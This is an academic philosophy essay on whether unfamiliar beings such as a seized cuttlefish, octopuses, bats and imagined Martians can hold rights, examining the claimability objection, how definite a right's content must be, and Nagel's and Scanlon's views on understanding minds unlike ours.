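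Sen's two tests are still useful for unfamiliar animals. Nobody knows what would save the cuttlefish, but an aquarium could try different prey and water temperatures, so people may be able to relieve its hunger, whereas they can do little to provide tranquillity. Sen's *Children and Human Rights* also applies the distinction between perfect and imperfect obligations to what society owes children. If claimability is a sensible requirement, it must be enough that a representative could say who owes an infant care, and Feinberg's argument for representing animals would then cover the cuttlefish too.

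### Whether a right needs an assigned duty-bearer

A bolder reply is that claimability is not an existence condition. The philosopher John Tasioulas takes this view, and his test for human rights shows why. According to Tasioulas, in *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, all human beings in a given historical period have a right to something if:

- having it serves a basic interest of each of them;
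- that interest is important enough, in each person's case, to justify imposing duties on others;
- those duties are feasible, given general facts about human nature and social life.

The test refers to duties on "others", but it doesn't require that everyone have these duties or that anyone already know who does. In his reply to O'Neill, Tasioulas distinguishes whether a right exists from whether it is unfulfilled and whether someone has violated it. We can see that a person is going without something they have a right to before we identify who bears the duty, though we may need to identify a duty-bearer before we can accuse anyone of a violation.

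Tasioulas also explains why it is often unclear who owes the duty. A state, a family or an international agency could keep someone out of severe poverty, and the best choice varies with time and place. It would be odd if people had no right to escape poverty because there were too many acceptable ways of helping them. Sometimes circumstances determine who has the duty, without any institution assigning it. He imagines an isolated religious community in the Australian interior that has supported itself for decades until its crops fail. If the Australian government could feed the community cheaply, it would seem to violate the members' rights by letting them go hungry, even though it did nothing to cause the shortage.

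Tasioulas faces a difficulty because a claim-right consists in someone owing a duty to the holder. The right can exist even if nobody knows who owes the duty. The victim of a hit-and-run driver, for example, has a right to compensation even if the police never find the driver, because there is a fact about who was driving. In the cuttlefish case, there may be no fact about who owes the duty. If the aquarium and the university are equally suited to feeding the animal, and neither has agreed to do it, it is hard to see what makes it true that one of them already owes the animal its food.

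Adina Preda, a philosopher at Trinity College Dublin, therefore argues that the convincing version of O'Neill's objection concerns correlativity, the matching of rights with duties, rather than claimability. The worry is that a duty to provide food may not be one that everyone in the world could have. Preda doubts this, and concludes that rights to goods and services can, as far as the concept of a right goes, be general. But she accepts that such rights would probably differ from those in international documents, and she does not argue that any exist. Cruft (2022) goes further and defends moral rights to goods and services that exist before any law.

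In *The force of the claimability objection to the human right to subsistence*, Tomalty (2014) considers the two standard replies to O'Neill. One is that a right can exist without being claimable, and the other is that the right to subsistence is claimable after all. Tomalty concludes that both fail if the right is read conventionally, as entitling everyone to the material means of subsistence, including other people's help in getting them. The underlying problem is that people do not seem to owe the corresponding duties *to* anyone in particular.

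That verdict on Tasioulas's reply seems right if human rights are claim-rights in the usual sense, because somebody must then owe the duty, even if we don't know who. But part of his reply still holds. He suggests that everyone may have a duty not to obstruct arrangements for assigning the work, and perhaps to help set them up when the burden is reasonable. It is not absurd for everyone to have this duty. For example, the customs officers could have a duty to the cuttlefish to phone the aquarium, even if neither they nor the aquarium yet had a duty to feed it.

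### Who could owe the goods

The other standard reply is that the right is claimable because someone does owe the goods. Collins tests possible duty-bearers against three conditions. Some agent must wrong the holder if the holder goes without; this must not depend on any specific institutional arrangement; and the holder or a representative must be permitted to use threats or coercion to obtain the goods. She also assumes that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

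One candidate for bearing the duty is the main institution under which a person lives, whatever form it takes, but that institution may be too weak. Collins (2016) gives the example of healthcare in Gaza, which Hamas might have been unable to guarantee because Egypt and Israel controlled the borders that medical equipment had to cross. Each of the three might owe Gazans some help, or an attempt to coordinate with the others, but none could owe them adequate healthcare if none could secure it alone.

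Another candidate is humanity as a whole. But humanity cannot make decisions as a group, and if it failed in its duty, people who had given generously would count as wrongdoers along with those who had given nothing. The philosopher Bill Wringe defends collective duties of this kind. If two strangers can save a drowning toddler only by working together, he argues, each must take steps towards cooperating because together they have a duty to save the child. Collins replies with a simpler explanation, that each should take a step because the other will probably do the same, and then the child will live.

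Collins's explanation also fits the port. Perhaps the officers have custody of the cuttlefish, the aquarium has a suitable tank and the university employs someone who understands related species. If the officers and the aquarium ask for help and the university ignores them, the university is at fault. Blaming all three would be unfair, so it makes sense to give each a separate duty to cooperate. But none of these is a duty to make sure the animal gets what it needs.

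Tomalty's own solution is a "practical" interpretation of the right to subsistence. Kahn (2020), in *Beyond Claim-Rights*, groups it with accounts on which people hold their human rights against their own governments, and Collins sees it as part of a shift towards theories that start from human rights practice since 1945. Holding the right against one's own government gives most people an identifiable duty-bearer, but Kahn objects that many governments cannot provide everything on the international list to all their residents. The solution also makes the right depend on a particular political practice, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that people have human rights simply because they are human.

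No similar practice makes a government responsible for the cuttlefish, but a government could create one, for instance by giving an agency the care of seized animals or by appointing a legal guardian. On a practical reading, the cuttlefish would lack a right because governments had not yet made such an arrangement, not because its life is strange.

### A right to have one's needs considered

Collins concludes that there are no human rights to socioeconomic goods, and proposes a right to "socioeconomic consideration" instead. It develops Sen's idea, but changes the content of the right to match the duty. Each person has a claim on every moral agent, whether an individual or an organised group, that:

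1. the agent deliberate reasonably, in the light of the evidence, about what, if anything, they should do to help the person get the good in question;
2. the agent not give the person unfair consideration in that deliberation;
3. the agent act accordingly, if they reasonably conclude that they should do something.

Everyone can owe this to everyone, Collins argues, so it satisfies O'Neill's demand.

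Rettig objects that finding an effective way to help can take research, moral reflection and time, and that billions of people work long hours or lack the education and information they would need. He acknowledges that Collins could restrict the duty to people able to perform it, but it would then no longer fall on everyone. Rettig also objects that a right to food should entitle people to actual assistance, not just to a procedure. Finally, he argues that we can see whether someone has destroyed another person's only means of subsistence, but not whether a stranger has deliberated fairly. Collins replies that violations of civil and political rights can also go undetected.

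The complaint about thinness is the most serious, though "merely procedural" is a little unfair, since the third duty requires action. Still, Collins's account does not guarantee that anyone will end up with food. If every agent reasonably concludes that someone else is better placed to help, they have all respected the hungry person's right. Rettig's objection about detection is stronger against private individuals than against organisations. If a customs service has made no calls, kept no notes and asked no vet, that is good evidence that it did not deliberate properly.

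A right to consideration suits the cuttlefish unusually well, because the animal first needs someone to find out what is wrong, and people can owe it a reasonable inquiry without knowing its proper diet. Demanding a separate inquiry from every person on earth for every hungry animal would be excessive, but Sen notes that reflection itself takes time, and that the duty often amounts to a willingness to look into a matter when it seems relevant. This would require quite a lot of the officers standing beside the tank and nothing of most people, who will never hear of the cuttlefish.

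### Whether human rights are claim-rights at all

Kahn thinks the search for duty-bearers mistakenly assumes that human rights are claim-rights. Theories that treat them this way have trouble including healthcare and education, which the Universal Declaration lists as human rights. If individuals owe the duties, it is unclear which individuals, and if governments owe them, many cannot pay. Kahn would rather give up the theory than drop these rights. On her account, calling something a human right means it is so important that governing bodies should give it priority over most other aims, and that all moral agents have weighty duties to help build a social order that guarantees it to everyone. Those duties may include creating institutions that do not yet exist.

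Da Silva (2024), in *In Defense of Claim Rights*, replies that Kahn's appeal to practice is selective. International practice allows states to provide only a "minimum core" of some social rights immediately and to improve access over time, which does not suggest that everything on the list has the highest priority. His main objection is that Kahn overlooks the individual. A state without a public health programme may be unjust, but a person who cannot get a vaccine necessary for basic health can plausibly say that this wrongs *them*. On his account, whoever wrongs a right-holder in this way owes them an explanation or compensation. He also thinks that collective bodies can owe such duties, and that a right can leave open which of several bodies must act.

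Da Silva also responds to Valentini, who argues in *Rethinking moral claim rights* (2023) that philosophers should either stop using the concept of a claim-right or rethink its purpose. In her view, the term covers a family of moral positions. He replies that claim-rights can take different forms as long as each gives the holder standing to complain to a particular duty-bearer.

Da Silva has identified something that people usually want from a right and that Kahn's account lacks. But allowing several possible duty-bearers does not by itself settle who must answer when all of them do nothing. If the aquarium and the university each assumed that the other would act, the cuttlefish's representative would still want to know which of them owed an explanation. One answer is that each must explain why it did not make inquiries. This brings Da Silva close to Collins, at least until somebody takes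 on the duty.

If Kahn's approach extended to animals, the officers and the aquarium would have reason to help create a service for seized animals, whether or not this cuttlefish had a personal complaint. Under Da Silva's approach, the cuttlefish would have a complaint once there was someone to complain about. It could not understand an explanation, but a representative could, and a better tank would be a form of compensation. In a note, Da Silva says that representatives resolve many of the difficulties raised by infants and nonhuman right-holders, and that some claimants, such as rivers, may have no moral rights.

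### The same objection for humans and other beings

Suppose the officers find a small child at the port instead. The child has no known relatives, speaks a language nobody recognises and refuses to eat. If no institution has assigned anyone to care for such children, O'Neill's argument applies just as it did to the cuttlefish. It implies that the child has a right not to be attacked, but does not yet have a right to be fed by anyone in particular. Most people would reject that conclusion, perhaps because they think being there is enough to give the officers a duty to feed the child. But that reasoning would also give the officers a duty to feed the cuttlefish.

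The child's claim may well be much stronger than the cuttlefish's, and it may justify a greater sacrifice by the officers. But the claimability objection does not explain this difference. Its steps concern the number of possible helpers, the limits of what each can do and the lack of an assignment, not the holder's species or how well anyone understands its life. The objection therefore counts against unassigned rights to food and care for both humans and cuttlefish or for neither, and even if it is sound, both keep their rights against torture.

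Unfamiliarity could still make a duty harder to assign, because there may be no expert to take it on. Any adult knows roughly what a hungry child needs, but perhaps nobody knows that about the cuttlefish. Even so, people can assign someone to find out, as hospitals do when they refer a patient with unexplained symptoms to a specialist. The content of the animal's right remains in doubt, but that is a separate question from who owes the duty.

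Griffin cannot easily use O'Neill's objection against Martians. He counts minimum provision among the basic human rights, and Tomalty lists him among those who think the right to subsistence includes duties of assistance. If human beings can have such a right before anyone has assigned all of those duties, the lack of an assigned duty-bearer does not prevent a Martian from having one.

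## Whether a right's content must be settled in advance

Suppose the port authority appoints a guardian for the cuttlefish and the aquarium agrees to feed it. The aquarium now owes the animal suitable food, but nobody knows what that is. It tries live crabs, then small fish, then colder water, and discovers after a month that the animal eats only in the dark. Did the cuttlefish have a right to be fed in the dark throughout that month, or only once someone knew it needed this?

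Griffin's manageability premise requires a right's content to be definite, which could mean settled, known or laid down. The arguments for fixing content in advance differ in which of these they support.

### Reasons to fix content early

The most obvious reason to settle a right's content in advance is that people need to know what to avoid. In *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), the philosopher David Schmidtz compares rights to right-of-way rules for drivers. Drivers do better when they know beforehand who goes first. If they stopped at every crossing to discuss whose journey mattered more, they would get home late and might find it undignified.

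Settling a right's content late can also be unfair. If a court fined a laboratory for keeping octopuses in "unsuitable" tanks, the laboratory could reasonably complain that nobody had told it which tanks were suitable.

Vague rights also invite abuse. Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, points out that governments can sign a loosely worded agreement and wrongly believe they have committed to the same thing. He also discusses the legal scholar Eric Posner's complaint that when treaties contain a great many rights, a state can excuse neglecting one by saying it spent its money on the others. Posner's complaint has more to do with the number and cost of rights than with vagueness, since a government that could afford only fifty of its hundred precisely worded duties would have the same excuse. When a right is vague, a government can instead claim that whatever it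 provided was enough.

These are good reasons to want definite rights, but they don't show that indefinite rights don't exist. According to Simpson, a fully definite system of human rights would have to specify who holds each right, what it contains, how stringent it is, which duties it creates, who has them, which take priority and what the exceptions are. He thinks no system could do all this. Almost everyone agrees there is a human right against torture, for example, yet people still argue about what counts as torture, whether emergencies create exceptions and who must enforce the ban. If such open questions prevented a right from existing, there would be no right against torture.

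### Steiner's demand that rights never conflict

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner gives a more ambitious reason for definite content. In his view, rights exist to settle whose freedom gives way when people's plans conflict, so a set of rights with contradictory verdicts would be useless. He therefore requires rights to be "compossible", or jointly possible. Dowding and van Hees (2003), in *The Construction of Rights*, define a system of rights as compossible to the extent that everyone can exercise their rights without creating conflicting duties.

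In one of Steiner's examples, a florist has promised to deliver flowers to a wedding and has also agreed to return a rented van. If the owner is entitled to have the van back immediately and the florist has no other way to make the delivery, the florist cannot do both. By Steiner's test, the customer's claim to the delivery and the owner's claim to the van cannot both be genuine rights.

Animals' rights could easily conflict in the same way. Suppose the aquarium has one spare tank, but the cuttlefish needs cool water and a rescued seahorse needs warm water. If each has a right to suitable conditions, the aquarium cannot satisfy both rights. *A Review of Hillel Steiner's An Essay on Rights* attributes such conflicts to treating "right" as another word for "interest", because interests conflict. Raz's more careful interest theory does not turn every interest into a right, but the resulting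 duties may still conflict.

Steiner's solution is to describe rights as titles to particular physical things at particular times. If a van belongs to the rental company from noon, the customer has no claim to use it that afternoon. A broad duty, such as a nurse's duty to make a patient comfortable, must be shorthand for definite actions like bringing a pillow or helping the patient sit up. Otherwise someone must supply the details after a dispute has begun, which Steiner regards as a nightmare.

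Dowding and van Hees object that this solution leaves people with hardly any rights. If a right covered only actions that no one else could legitimately get in the way of, it would not cover even posting a letter two minutes from now, because someone else might be using the letterbox then. They prefer to distinguish having a right from being able to exercise it. Many people can have a right to buy a ticket for the same concert, even though there are too few tickets for everyone.

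Another objection concerns Steiner's claim that rights are compossible, meaning they can all be exercised together, only if the actions they involve do not overlap in the things, places and times they use. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) argues that avoiding overlap is sufficient but not necessary, because people can sometimes perform two overlapping actions together. For instance, two cuttlefish that thrive in the same water could share an aquarium's spare tank, so the keepers would not need to divide it between them in advance.

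Schmidtz questions whether it is so bad to fill in a right's details later. Children first learn never to lie, then learn to make exceptions when the truth would hurt someone for no good reason. Judges refine legal rights in a similar way. In Schmidtz's view, detailed specifications usually come from resolving disputes, so people cannot look them up beforehand. Schmidtz also holds that only conflicts that actually happen are worth resolving.

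Even if Steiner is right that genuine rights cannot conflict, this requires only that their content be settled. If there were a fact about whether the wedding or the van owner took priority, the two rights would not contradict each other, even if nobody knew that fact. The florist would still need the content to be known or laid down to decide where to drive. That shows the practical value of clear rules, but a right can exist even when it is inconvenient to apply.

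### Hart's open texture

H. L. A. Hart, the defender of the choice theory, argued that nobody can write a rule that settles every case in advance. His chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, from *The Concept of Law* (1961), discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart says rules have an "open texture", meaning that they are clear in familiar cases and uncertain in others. Extra rules of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

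Hart thinks the problem stems from two human limits more basic than those of language. One is ignorance of fact, since lawmakers cannot foresee what nature and human inventiveness will produce. They could provide for everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew every feature and every possible combination.

The other limit is that their aims are partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles decided that quiet was worth more than the convenience of driving through the park. They had not thought of toy cars, so they did not decide whether quiet was worth more than children's enjoyment of them, and a judge has no earlier decision to discover. Someone has to weigh the two interests when the case arises, which makes the rule's aim more definite.

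Lawmakers can avoid this only by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" rigidly, for example as anything with wheels and a motor. This makes the law more predictable, but Hart says they then settle future cases "in the dark" and will sometimes ban things they have no reason to ban. An agency that required laboratories to give octopuses the dose of painkiller that suits mice would make the same mistake.

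The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart still relied too heavily on words. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes their 1958 debate, in which Fuller challenged the idea that wording alone settles some cases. He imagined citizens who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids it. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. If he was right, complete specification in words is even less achievable than Hart supposed. Yet people can still follow the rule because they understand roughly what it is for.

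Hart also describes how a legislature can handle cases that vary too much for a simple rule. It can require employers to provide a "safe system" of work and leave a specialist body to write detailed regulations after studying each industry. In other areas, courts apply a standard such as reasonable care, and people may learn only afterwards exactly what it required of them. A simple rule works well against killing because few considerations outweigh the importance of life, and the main exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to state. Even a loose standard is clear at the extremes, so people can recognise some systems of work as unsafe without a regulation.

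The same methods are available for animals. A ban on torturing octopuses for entertainment could be a simple rule, like the rule against killing. Requiring decent housing for octopuses is more like requiring a safe system of work, so a legislature could set a general standard and ask specialists to work out the details for each species. Ignorance about octopuses is therefore a reason to choose one legal method over another.

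Hart was writing about law, where a rule's content can be unsettled, not just unknown, because nobody has yet decided it. Moral rights may be different. If, as Gardner says, a moral right covers exactly what its justification supports, that justification may settle a case nobody has considered. So open texture is a strong objection to requiring that a right's content be completely laid down, but a weaker objection to requiring that it be settled.

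### Duties that change with circumstances

Joseph Raz doubts that a right comes with a complete list of duties. On his view, a right is the *ground* of duties, a reason for holding other people to them, and the same ground can support different duties in different conditions. Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, quotes Raz's example of the right to political participation. The right is not new, but it requires governments to publish their plans before deciding on them only in modern states, which have huge bureaucracies. Nobody could have listed that duty before such bureaucracies existed, and a list written today would leave out duties that depend on future institutions.

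An animal's right could develop in the same way. Suppose an octopus has a right that researchers not cause it avoidable pain. Until someone finds a painkiller that works on octopuses, the right might require researchers to avoid some operations. Once they have a safe one, it might require them to use it.

Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, objects to the idea of one right with many duties. Officials often say that the right against torture includes duties not to torture, to help victims and to investigate. Phillips prefers to say there are three rights, each with its own duty. Suppose a victim wants medical help but releases the state from its duty to investigate. If there is only one right, it seems wrong to say either that the victim has waived it or kept it. If there are three, the victim has given up one of them.

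This is a reasonable way to count rights, but it does not reduce the need for later additions. When governments acquired a duty to publish their plans, Phillips would say citizens gained a new right, whereas Raz would say an old right had given rise to a new duty. On either account, nobody could have listed every right or duty in advance.

The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick gives an example of a right that exists before anyone owes the corresponding duty. Under Scotland's Succession Act of 1964, when someone dies without a will and leaves children, the children "shall have the right to the whole of the intestate estate". They acquire this right before a court has confirmed an executor to distribute the property, so nobody yet has a duty to pass the estate on to them. The right already helps determine who will owe that duty, because someone with a right in a solvent estate takes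 priority over other candidates for executor.

Jonker thinks that Raz's and MacCormick's examples are compatible with the usual view that every claim-right matches a duty, so long as the right and the duty are equally abstract. He distinguishes three ways in which a right can be abstract:

- It can be *general*, covering many kinds of action. The right to personal security, for example, covers both assault and imprisonment, and matches an equally general duty to respect people's security.
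- It can be *unspecified*, so that what it requires depends on circumstances. The right to political participation matches a duty to do whatever secures participation.
- It can be *indefinite*, in that it picks out the holder or the duty-bearer only by a description. The children's right matches a duty that belongs to whoever will be appointed executor.

According to Jonker, people overlook these abstract duties because of how they talk. Campaigners describe rights in sweeping terms, while anyone who has a duty wants to know precisely what to do. That seems right, and it explains why a duty to do "whatever secures participation" sounds odd. Such a duty gives little guidance by itself, but someone who has it can still work out where to start. If the aquarium owes the cuttlefish whatever food it needs, the aquarium must first find out what food that is.

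MacCormick's example is easy to accept partly because Scottish law has a procedure for choosing an executor. There was no such procedure for the cuttlefish at the port, so it was much less clear that "whoever will feed it" described anybody. Leaving a right's content open is likewise less troubling when there is a way to settle it later. For example, in its Estrellita ruling on a woolly monkey, Ecuador's Constitutional Court recognised rights for wild animals and left much of the detail to later legislation.

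Jonker's account also allows duties to right-holders whom nobody can yet identify. He imagines a man who sets a trap at the border of a country whose law gives no rights to people outside it. Before anyone crosses, no particular foreigner has a legal right against him, but he owes whoever crosses a duty not to injure them. A company about to drain an unexplored lake could similarly owe something to whatever sentient animals live there. Jonker leaves open whether the interest theory can explain rights held by someone so indefinite.

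### The uses of abstraction

O'Neill argued that welfare rights, which are rights to goods or services such as food and medical care, are not claimable until someone assigns the duties. Adam Etinson, in *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction*, replies that her objection applies most naturally to abstract rights, whether or not they are welfare rights. Her test is mainly whether we can identify the duty-bearer, but people need to know more than that to claim something. A prisoner who knows that the state owes all prisoners "humane treatment" knows exactly whom to complain to, but may have no idea whether humane treatment includes a window. A right to free lessons at the village school is a welfare right, yet its content is fairly clear.

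This makes the objection harder to accept, because it now applies to rights to liberty and security as well as rights to food. Etinson considers whether international, regional and national laws could supply the missing detail. They often do, but this would not help someone who thinks people had the moral right before any such law existed. Etinson also doubts that claimability is a necessary feature of rights.

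Simpson also defends abstraction as useful in itself. Citing Etinson, he gives the example of the universal right to an adequate standard of living. "Adequate" is deliberately vague because people need different resources in different places. A guaranteed supply of winter coats would be vital in northern Norway but pointless in Singapore. Simpson adds that short, general declarations are easier for the public to read and for governments to accept, although some of that agreement may be superficial.

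Abstraction is even more useful for rights that would cover many species. A right to suitable living conditions could apply to every species of cephalopod, whereas a right to a tank of a certain size would suit only a few. This weakens Griffin's argument from difference, that rights shaped by human life may not fit other agents. A human being and a Martian could both have a right to bodily security even if it protected different organs in each. The more their lives differed, the more abstract their common right would have to be, but they could still share one.

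Rights can be too abstract, however. Simpson warns that an account of human rights that cannot guide action may have no practical force. A laboratory that decides for itself what "suitable" means can call almost any tank suitable. Abstract rights therefore work best when someone other than the duty-bearer interprets them.

### Whether exceptions belong to a right's content

Most rights seem to have exceptions, and philosophers disagree about whether a complete description of a right would have to include them. Feinberg's well-known example is a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights* (1995), shows that four natural claims about the case cannot all be true:

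1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without permission.
3. So it is wrong for anyone else to use it without permission.
4. But it is not wrong for the hiker to use it.

Shafer-Landau gives up the first claim. On his view, called specificationism, the owner's right never covered emergencies like this one, so the hiker did not infringe it. He holds that rights are absolute but narrower than people tend to assume. Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson defend infringement theory. They think the right does cover the cabin during the blizzard and the hiker justifiably infringes it, which is why the hiker should pay for the damage.

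Specificationism appears to require enormous foresight. Feinberg objects that nobody has fully specified even one right, and that if every exception is part of a right's content, we are badly ignorant of what rights we have. Shafer-Landau accepts that a full specification may be impossible, because new circumstances can always force people to reconsider. But he says no opponent has shown "that a right can exist only if its full content is knowable". We can know most of a right's content without knowing all of it, and we can be confident that the hiker may enter the cabin even if we haven't considered every other emergency.

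That reply directly challenges the manageability premise. If it succeeds, a right can have settled content that nobody fully knows. A sceptic might answer that if the list of exceptions never ends, there is no settled content to know. Shafer-Landau replies that something can be determinate even if no one could know all of it. The sceptic would then have to show that we could discover every truth about rights, which is a large claim about the nature of morality.

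Under infringement theory, people need less foresight to describe a right because they can leave out the exceptions. But they still have to decide when an infringement is justified. Shafer-Landau argues that this is the same problem as deciding what the exceptions are, since both require weighing the owner's claim against the hiker's life. People therefore face hard judgements in unexpected cases under either theory.

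Thomson raises a different worry about specificationism. If we first decide when killing is permissible and then tailor the right to life to fit, the right cannot explain why some killings are wrong. Shafer-Landau answers that a right might have only a few general exceptions, which people could apply to new cases without deciding each case first. This is plausible for killing, where, as Hart noted, the exceptions are few, but less convincing for rights over property or living conditions, where there are likely to be many.

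Shafer-Landau questions whether the compensation the hiker appears to owe the owner supports infringement theory. He points out that a driver who fills a car at a petrol station owes money without having infringed anyone's right, and that someone who runs across a lawn to save a drowning child owes the lawn's owner nothing. Compensation also varies in legal practice. Schauer, in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, observes that American governments typically compensate people whose property they take for a highway, but not people whose speech they restrict because of a clear and present danger. Soriano, in *Resolving Conflicts of Rights*, defends infringement theory against Shafer-Landau's criticisms.

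A compromise would build only some exceptions into a right. Hallie Liberto's *The Moral Specification of Rights* (2014) proposes that an exception is part of a right if and only if the broader moral theory justifies it on the same grounds as rights themselves. Suppose rights exist to protect their holders' interests, and an octopus has a right against painful procedures. An exception for surgery that spares the octopus worse pain later would then be part of the right. An exception for an experiment that benefits only human patients would not be part of it, so even a justified experiment would infringe the octopus's right.

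This compromise helps when people are still learning about the right-holder. If every exception is part of the right's content, researchers can say that the octopus never had a right against the experiment, and may feel no need to look for a less painful method. Shafer-Landau would rightly reply that moral costs can remain even when nobody has violated a right, but calling the experiment an infringement makes those costs harder to ignore.

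### How much content an effective right needs

A right can be effective without its content being completely laid down, since Hart's argument shows that even the content of a ban on vehicles is not. The content also need not be completely known, or people would have no right against torture until they had resolved every dispute about what torture is. Requiring the content to be completely settled seems too demanding as well. There may be no fact about whether an octopus is owed a tank of 300 litres or one of 301, but this gives us no reason to doubt that it is owed more space than a bucket provides.

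A more reasonable version of the premise would require that we know part of the content and have some way to work out more. Human rights law has a similar idea, the "minimum core". In 1990 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights held that states must provide at least basic levels of things such as food, healthcare, housing and education. Governments therefore have definite obligations while the rest of the rights' content remains open.

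Simpson thinks the wish for definite rights is one reason to limit human rights to what people need for a decent life rather than a flourishing one. But a modest standard can still be imprecise, and he admits that words like "decent" are vague. A core is useful because people can recognise extreme failures without agreeing on exactly where the line falls, as they can with Hart's unsafe systems of work. The core also doesn't have to be the whole right. If it were, a state that had provided basic schooling would have no reason to provide anything better, and an aquarium that had kept a cuttlefish alive could stop trying to improve its tank.

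For the cuttlefish that ate only in the dark, the core would include clean seawater, protection from injury and a serious effort to find food it would accept. The aquarium knew enough to provide all of this from the first day. The animal could also have had a right to suitable food throughout the month, and that right would have required darkness, although nobody knew it. If the keepers searched carefully, they were not to blame for taking so long.

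Specifying the core of a right requires knowing something about what harms its holder. If people had no idea what would harm a creature, they could not say what its right forbade, and even the modest version of the premise would count against the right. But this should rarely happen with a creature that people have good reason to think has interests, because evidence that a creature can be harmed usually includes evidence of what harms it.

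## Thought experiments about minds and lives unlike ours

Philosophers can imagine creatures that clearly have interests even though nobody can tell what would harm them. James Griffin's argument from ignorance, which includes his remark that we do not know what it is like to be a Martian, relies on such beings. Imagined cases are good tests of this argument because they can separate things that usually go together, such as knowing how an experience feels and knowing what harms a being.

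### Nagel's bat

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made the phrase "what it is like" famous in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), where he asked whether physical science can explain the mind. He did not discuss rights. He holds that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. Few people doubt that bats are conscious, since they are mammals. Most bats find their way by sonar. They send out high-pitched shrieks, and their brains compare the shrieks with the echoes to work out the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of nearby objects. Humans learn much the same things by looking, but there is no reason to think that sonar feels like seeing, or like anything else humans can experience.

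Nagel says that imagining having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, whereas he wants to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. People can form at most a "schematic conception" of a bat's experience. They can tell from its body and behaviour that it feels some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust, but they cannot conceive of the particular way these feel to the bat.

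Nagel concludes that there are facts that humans can neither state nor comprehend but still have good reason to accept. To answer doubters, he pictures intelligent bats or Martians trying to imagine what it is like to be human. They might be unable to do it, and might decide that there was nothing precise to imagine. We know they would be wrong, because we know what it is like to be us. He also compares such facts to transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections and would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them.

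### Knowing how a life feels and knowing what harms it

Nagel's essay supports one of Griffin's premises. If humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, they are unlikely to do better with a Martian. But Griffin also needs the premise that people cannot say what they owe a being unless they know what its life is like, and bats count against that. Suppose a company installs a machine at the mouth of a cave, and its noise drowns out the echoes the bats use to hunt. The bats lose weight. A biologist could switch the machine off, weigh the bats again, and discover that it had been harming them, without knowing how sonar feels.

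People can also know how something feels without knowing that it harms them. Before doctors discovered the dangers of tobacco, smokers knew exactly what smoking was like but not what it did to their lungs. So knowing how something feels is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing that it does harm.

People can have evidence for something they do not understand at all. In another of Nagel's examples, someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. They have reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how. Similarly, a keeper whose cuttlefish always sickens after eating a certain food has reason to believe that the food harms it, even without knowing how.

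Griffin could reply that human rights protect autonomy, and that hunger and injury are easier to detect than interference with autonomy. Some wrongs to humans have no effects that an outsider could measure. If a Martian with no sense of privacy read someone's diary, it might never guess that it had done anything wrong. A schematic understanding of a life does leave gaps. But the Martian could notice that people hide their diaries and complain when others read them. It could also respect a request for privacy that made no sense to it. Beings that have plans can often protest when others interfere with their plans, so unfamiliar autonomous beings may be easier to learn about than bats.

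A creature that could not communicate would pose a harder problem, especially if its experiences had nothing in common with ours. Nagel thinks some conscious life elsewhere in the universe probably cannot be described even in our most general terms for experience. If words such as "pain" and "fear" did not apply to a creature, we might never find out what was bad for it. There could still be a fact about what harmed it, so the content of its right could be settled. It is less clear that anyone could owe it a duty they had no way of discovering. Permanent ignorance therefore supports the manageability premise more than temporary ignorance does.

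Nagel thinks our ignorance of other minds is usually only partial. In a note, he allows that imagining the lives of other species may be easier than he supposes. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and knowing what that is like might give someone a rough idea of what it is like to have a bat's sonar. He also proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who cannot have them. It might explain to a person blind from birth some of what seeing is like. It would leave something out, but it could convey the structure of the experience.

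Nagel's reversal also poses a problem for Griffin. A Martian philosopher could argue that Martians understand only Martian autonomy and should therefore confine rights to Martians. Their failure to imagine human life would show only that their minds are limited. Griffin could answer that rights, unlike experiences, depend partly on what duty-bearers can understand. But it is hard to accept that we would then have no rights of this kind against Martians who could not understand us, however badly they treated us.

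### Scanlon's comparability condition

Knowing that something harms a creature does not tell us how much the harm matters. The biologist at the cave may be sure that the bats are going hungry without knowing how their hunger compares with the wages workers would lose if the company shut down its machine. In "Contractualism and utilitarianism" (in Sen and Williams, eds., *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that a being can stand in moral relations with us only if such comparisons are possible.

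According to contractualism, moral rules are rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. Acting wrongly means doing something such rules would forbid, so morality is about what people can justify to one another. This appears to leave out anyone who cannot make agreements. Scanlon replies that a trustee can consider what it would be reasonable to accept or reject on such a being's behalf. In his view, morality applies to a being if it makes sense to speak of justifying something *to* a being of that kind. He suggests that this requires at least the following:

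- The being has a good, meaning that things can go better or worse for it.
- Its good is "sufficiently similar to our own" to provide a basis for comparison.
- It has a point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that being.

The idea of a trustee is not enough by itself, because someone could act as trustee for a tomato plant, a forest or an ant colony. Scanlon thinks these have a good, but that it is not comparable with ours in the right way, and that they have no point of view. Comparison matters because a trustee must consider both how much a rule hurts the being and what other people would lose under that rule and under the alternatives.

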